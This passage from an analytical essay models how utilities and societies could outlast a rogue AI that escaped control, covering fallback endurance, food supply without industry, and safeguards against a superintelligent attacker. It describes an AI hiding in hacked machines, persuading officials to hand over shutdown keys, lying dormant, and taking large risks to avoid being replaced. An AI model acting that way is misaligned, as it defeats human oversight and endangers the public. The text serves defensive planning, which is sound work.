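Here *e* and *t* are the middle estimates of endurance and holding time, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Only the ratio between the estimates matters. A fallback expected to last as long as needed has a 50 percent chance of lasting long enough. The chance rises to 77 percent if it is expected to last twice as long as needed, and to 88 percent if it is expected to last three times as long. Expected endurance has to be nearly five times the expected holding time for 95 percent confidence.

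The utility with 30 days of endurance therefore has an 88 percent chance of lasting through the first case but only a 7 percent chance in the second. Meeting Australia's three-month target by hand would raise these chances to 99 and 38 percent.

The errors might not be independent, because a severe attack could lengthen the emergency and also drive away staff and cut off supplies. If the errors had a correlation of −0.5, the 88 percent would fall to about 83 percent.

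### An added week or a faster decision

The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Known data centers | Rented and hacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 days of endurance) | 88% | 7% |
| Add a week of endurance | 92% | 11% |
| Decide within an hour | 90% | 7% |
| Take 22 days to decide | 49% | 5% |
| Halve the restoration time | 93% | 9% |
| Remove 99% of copies with an initial cut | – | 14% |
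| Start restoration immediately, in isolation | 97% | 50% |

If officials would decide within a day anyway, an added week of endurance helps more than a faster decision, because the week adds seven days and the faster decision saves only one. Per day, though, speed helps more in the first case. Endurance there is three times the holding time, so saving one day helps as much as adding three days of supplies. In the second case, the holding time is four times the endurance, so adding a day of supplies helps about as much as deciding four days sooner.

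When officials are slow to decide, speeding up the decision can help more than adding endurance. If they took 22 days, an extra week of endurance would raise the chance of lasting through the first case from 49 to 57 percent, while deciding within a day would raise it to 88 percent.

In the second case, deciding three days earlier would also leave about a quarter fewer copies to remove, but this would shorten the cleanup by only about two and a half days. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. These would shorten the decision and execution steps, which together take only 13 of the 120 days.

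Starting restoration immediately helps most because the steps then overlap. In the second case, the crew at an isolated plant with electricity and spare parts would work by hand for about 30 days instead of 120. The plant would still have to stay off outside networks for about 90 more days, bringing its total isolation to about four months, which is longer than the Australian target.

### The effect of a regional blackout

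A blackout adds a second test. The town has to get through the blackout itself, as well as the whole period of manual operation.

Suppose officials cut a region's power for 24 hours during the first case, and engineers need another 16 hours to restart the grid, as they did in Spain in 2025. A town with two days of stored water would have a 58 percent chance of lasting those 40 hours, assuming the same uncertainty in both estimates as before. If the two tests are independent, its chance of passing both would be about 51 percent, compared with 88 percent without the blackout. If the restart took two days, the chance of passing both would be about 29 percent.

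Enough generators and fuel to last a week without the grid would raise the town's chance of passing both tests from 51 to 82 percent. An extra week of manual operation with grid electricity would raise it by only four percentage points. A utility that can afford a few more days of endurance should therefore usually add them to blackout mode, where its endurance is shortest.

A blackout might speed up the shutdown, but in the second case even instant execution would save only 10 of the 120 days, unless crews used the outage to clear large numbers of infected machines.

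### What holding out indefinitely would demand

In the third case, larger stocks help only up to a point. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that officials can never establish that reconnecting is safe, and a 60 percent chance that the emergency resembles the second case. No finite stock can then have more than a 60 percent chance of lasting long enough. A 30-day stock has about a 4 percent chance, a three-month stock about 23 percent and a one-year stock about 53 percent.

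To last indefinitely, a service has to replace what it uses. If it starts with a stock *S*, uses *u* a day and receives *r* a day, it can continue for:

*E* = *S* / (*u* − *r*)

A waterworks with 30 days of treatment chemicals and no deliveries can run for 30 days. If deliveries replace half of what it uses, it can run for 60 days, and if they replace 90 percent, it can run for 300. If it then cuts its use by a tenth, deliveries cover everything it uses and its stock stops shrinking. Lowering the level of service can therefore help a fallback hold indefinitely.

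The same applies to skills. If a utility needs ten people who can run the plant by hand and loses one a year, it has to train one a year. If the training takes two years, it needs two trainees at any time, and someone who still knows enough to teach them.

How hard this would be depends mainly on whether the electricity comes back. In Gruetzemacher's example of indefinite containment, the electricity returns and only the networks stay off. Factories could still make chlorine and spare pumps, and take orders by post or courier. Without electricity, most of those factories would stop.

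The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit research group, studies the harder problem of feeding people after solar storms, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks disable power grids worldwide. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, add that people might cause a loss of electricity and industry themselves to stop a rogue AI. They estimate that the world has only a few months of stored food, which would probably run out before industry recovered.

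Without industry, farms would keep producing food, but less of it. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues fitted a statistical model to present-day harvests of four crops that supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. The model relates yields around the world to fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then reduced those inputs in the model to what farmers would still have.

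The diesel already above ground would run farm machinery for about a year. In that year, farmers would also use up the leftover fertilizer, roughly 12 percent of what they normally use. After that, they would have no fuel, pesticides or manufactured fertilizer, and would rely on cattle for plowing and manure.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
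| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses would vary by region. North America and Oceania would lose almost 48 percent after the first year, while Africa, where farms use fewer industrial inputs, would lose about 26 percent on average over both periods. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent. Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because they had no global data on improved crop varieties. They also assume that farmers could still get some supplies and send some food to market.

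Losing half the harvest might leave less than half of humanity without food, because much of the corn and soybean crop now feeds animals. Denkenberger and colleagues put preindustrial yields at about 1.3 dry tons per hectare a year. At four calories a gram, that would feed six or seven people per hectare before waste. The world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland could therefore feed nine or ten billion people. The population is already more than eight billion, so there would be little room for spoilage or bad weather.

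Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are more optimistic. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, they conclude that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. ALLFED researchers have proposed methods such as planting more land, growing more potatoes and lentils, and extracting calories from leaves. Many remain untested at scale, and farmers would have to adopt them within months.

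Moving the food could be harder than growing it. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest fitting ships with sails and using horses or cattle to pull converted cars. Some city residents would have to move closer to farms, and governments would need to agree on this with each other beforehand.

ALLFED has also worked on heat and electricity. Its researchers showed in 2025 that people could convert a household oven into a wood-burning heater, and studied using modified cars to generate electricity from wood gas. ALLFED reported that it had to halve its budget that year after losing much of its funding from one donor.

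The people running these systems would also wear down. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) argue that existing disaster psychology assumes stable institutions and an eventual recovery. They treat people's psychological capacity as something a society needs to stay stable. A crew may accept double shifts for a month if it expects normal life to return, but an indefinite fallback would need shifts that people could work for years.

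### Designing out the worst failures

A society could change its equipment so that a surviving AI could do less harm, instead of stockpiling for years of manual operation. A plant that could run safely while copies of the AI remained elsewhere would not have to wait for neutralization, so its sum would no longer include *N*.

Steffenson, who manages research on critical functions at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, argues for such changes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. For three decades, defenders have caught up as attackers found new methods. Steffenson doubts that they always will, noting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Functions that cannot be allowed to fail should therefore not depend entirely on defenders keeping up with attackers who have AI.

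Under the laboratory's method, engineers identify those functions, work out how the plant delivers them, and make sure software cannot cause the worst failures. For example, a waterworks could fit a chemical pump too small to deliver a poisonous dose at any setting. An intruder could still stop the pump or make it run too fast.

Utilities can do this and keep their digital controls. Steffenson rejects disconnecting everything, and *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) likewise presents manual overrides and analog backups as one layer of protection. It recommends separating networks so that an intruder in a water controller can't reach the power grid, and keeping paper records and manual signaling systems for when networks fail.

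In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater extend the approach to an AI far more intelligent than people. They hypothesize that even such an AI would have to obey the limits of physics, mathematics and computation, so engineers could build defenses on those limits. They illustrate this with two people exchanging a secret message that an AI is trying to read. As the AI becomes more capable, the two move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

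As a last defense, two people can encrypt their messages with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help an attacker. Officials could use such pads to verify shutdown orders, but they would have to deliver the keys by hand in advance. A one-gigabyte drive would hold enough key material for a million messages of 1,000 characters each.

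People are a weaker point than the mathematics, because an AI could try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to act together. If an AI had a 20 percent chance of persuading each of three officials, and the chances were independent, it would persuade all three less than 1 percent of the time. But the extra people would add little protection if one convincing lie could fool all three, which might happen.

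Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect such safeguards to slow an attacker and make it easier to detect, which gives defenders longer to respond, but they do not promise perfect defense. Some familiar safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Isolation, for example, did not stop Stuxnet. Physical limits protect a plant only if its engineers have found every route around them, including the laptops and USB drives that staff carry in.

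Gruetzemacher builds on this work by dividing loss-of-control scenarios into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. Better engineering could move some scenarios from the second group into the first. For example, power stations could have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots could be designed to stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorization. Such measures would also make containment more likely to work, which would shorten the execution step and limit the damage.

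### Earlier orders and deterrence

Gruetzemacher claims that resilience makes leaders more willing to order a shutdown. For example, if a regional blackout would cost $10 billion and could prevent $100 billion in damage, it is worth ordering when the chance of preventing that damage exceeds 10 percent. If good fallbacks cut the cost to $2 billion, the chance would only have to exceed 2 percent, and officials would probably have enough evidence to act sooner.

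A better fallback would then both raise *E* and lower *D*. In the first case with a 22-day decision, an extra week of endurance increased the chance of success from 49 to 57 percent. If that extra week also led officials to decide in seven days, the chance would be about 81 percent. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and officials can only consider fallbacks they know about and trust. A utility that tests its manual operation and reports the results gives them a better reason to act than one that only has a written plan.

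Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience could deter an AI from attacking. An AI considering a takeover would be less sure of success if people could manage without the systems it planned to seize. The threat of a shutdown would also be more believable, because a shutdown would hurt people less.

This applies only to an AI that plans ahead and weighs its chances, so it would not prevent accidents. Gruetzemacher also notes that an AI expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks. Even a small chance of success could seem worthwhile if the AI would otherwise lose everything.

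In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to rival countries. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, partly to deter conflict. They draw on the Cold War, which offers decades of evidence about how governments respond to threats, but there is no comparable record for AIs.

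Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that a backup plan might deter terrorists, who might not bother to attack civilization if they knew it would survive. But knowing about the plan could also make people less careful about protecting the grid. The researchers had no data on which effect is stronger, so their estimates assume that the two cancel out on average.

### Objections

Preparing for every case would be expensive. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of $20 billion to protect the US grid from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, and scale it up to about $100 billion for the world. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. They rule out storing years of food as too expensive.

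Their own plan would cost about $30 million because it would pay for radios, tested instructions and agreements instead of new infrastructure. About $5 million would go to a shortwave network with 10 two-way stations and 4,000 receivers connected to printers. With these receivers, 80 percent of the world's people would live within about 40 kilometers of printed instructions, roughly a day's travel without a motor vehicle. If the preparations stayed useful for 25 years, their cost would average $1.2 million a year.

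Denkenberger and colleagues compared this spending with research on AI safety, using a Monte Carlo model, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input. One version gave an 88 percent chance, and the other about 50 percent, that the last of the $30 million would do more for humanity's long-term future than the same money spent on AI safety. The inputs were largely personal judgments. Answers to a conference poll implied that the plan would cut the long-term damage by 40 percent on average, while one of the paper's authors put the figure at 3 percent. Denkenberger also co-founded ALLFED. The model is better evidence that basic planning is cheap than that it is the best use of the money.

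Steffenson replies to the cost objection by comparing a one-time redesign with defensive spending that never ends, but gives no figures for either. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience can pay for itself even if no catastrophe occurs. If AI accidents become common, a country that recovers from them cheaply will keep more of AI's benefits than one that merely adopted AI first. This is a good reason to pay for fallbacks that last days or weeks, which would cover most accidents, but a weaker reason to prepare for years of manual operation.

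A fallback in one service may be of little use if another fails. A town needs electricity, water, hospitals and food. If each fallback has an independent 88 percent chance of lasting long enough, the chance that all four do is about 60 percent. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because how long each must last depends on how soon the same AI is stopped.

Covering everyone also costs much more than covering most people. If redesigning a water system cost $2 million, redesigning the 4,500 largest in the United States would cost $9 billion and protect nearly 80 percent of the people on water systems. Redesigning the other 45,500 to protect the rest would cost about another $9 billion, even at $200,000 each.

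This is a reason to start with the largest systems and the most basic needs, not to leave everything unprotected. Gruetzemacher would start with food because researchers already know a good deal about feeding people after a catastrophe, though no government has acted on their findings.

A dormant AI might outlast any stockpile, or attack again before a utility had refilled it. If a utility used 20 days of its 30-day supply in the first attack and could then put back only half a day's worth each day, refilling would take 40 days. If the AI attacked again halfway through, the utility would have only 20 days of supplies. An AI could also wait for years while budgets shrank and the people who remembered the emergency retired.

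Waiting has risks for the AI too. Its hiding places may fail or be discovered, the passwords it stole may stop working, and newer AI systems may help defenders find it. Waiting also gives utilities time to install protections that don't depend on stocks or memory. An undersized chemical pump, for example, limits the dose equally well whether an attack comes next week or in ten years, as long as nobody replaces it with a larger one.
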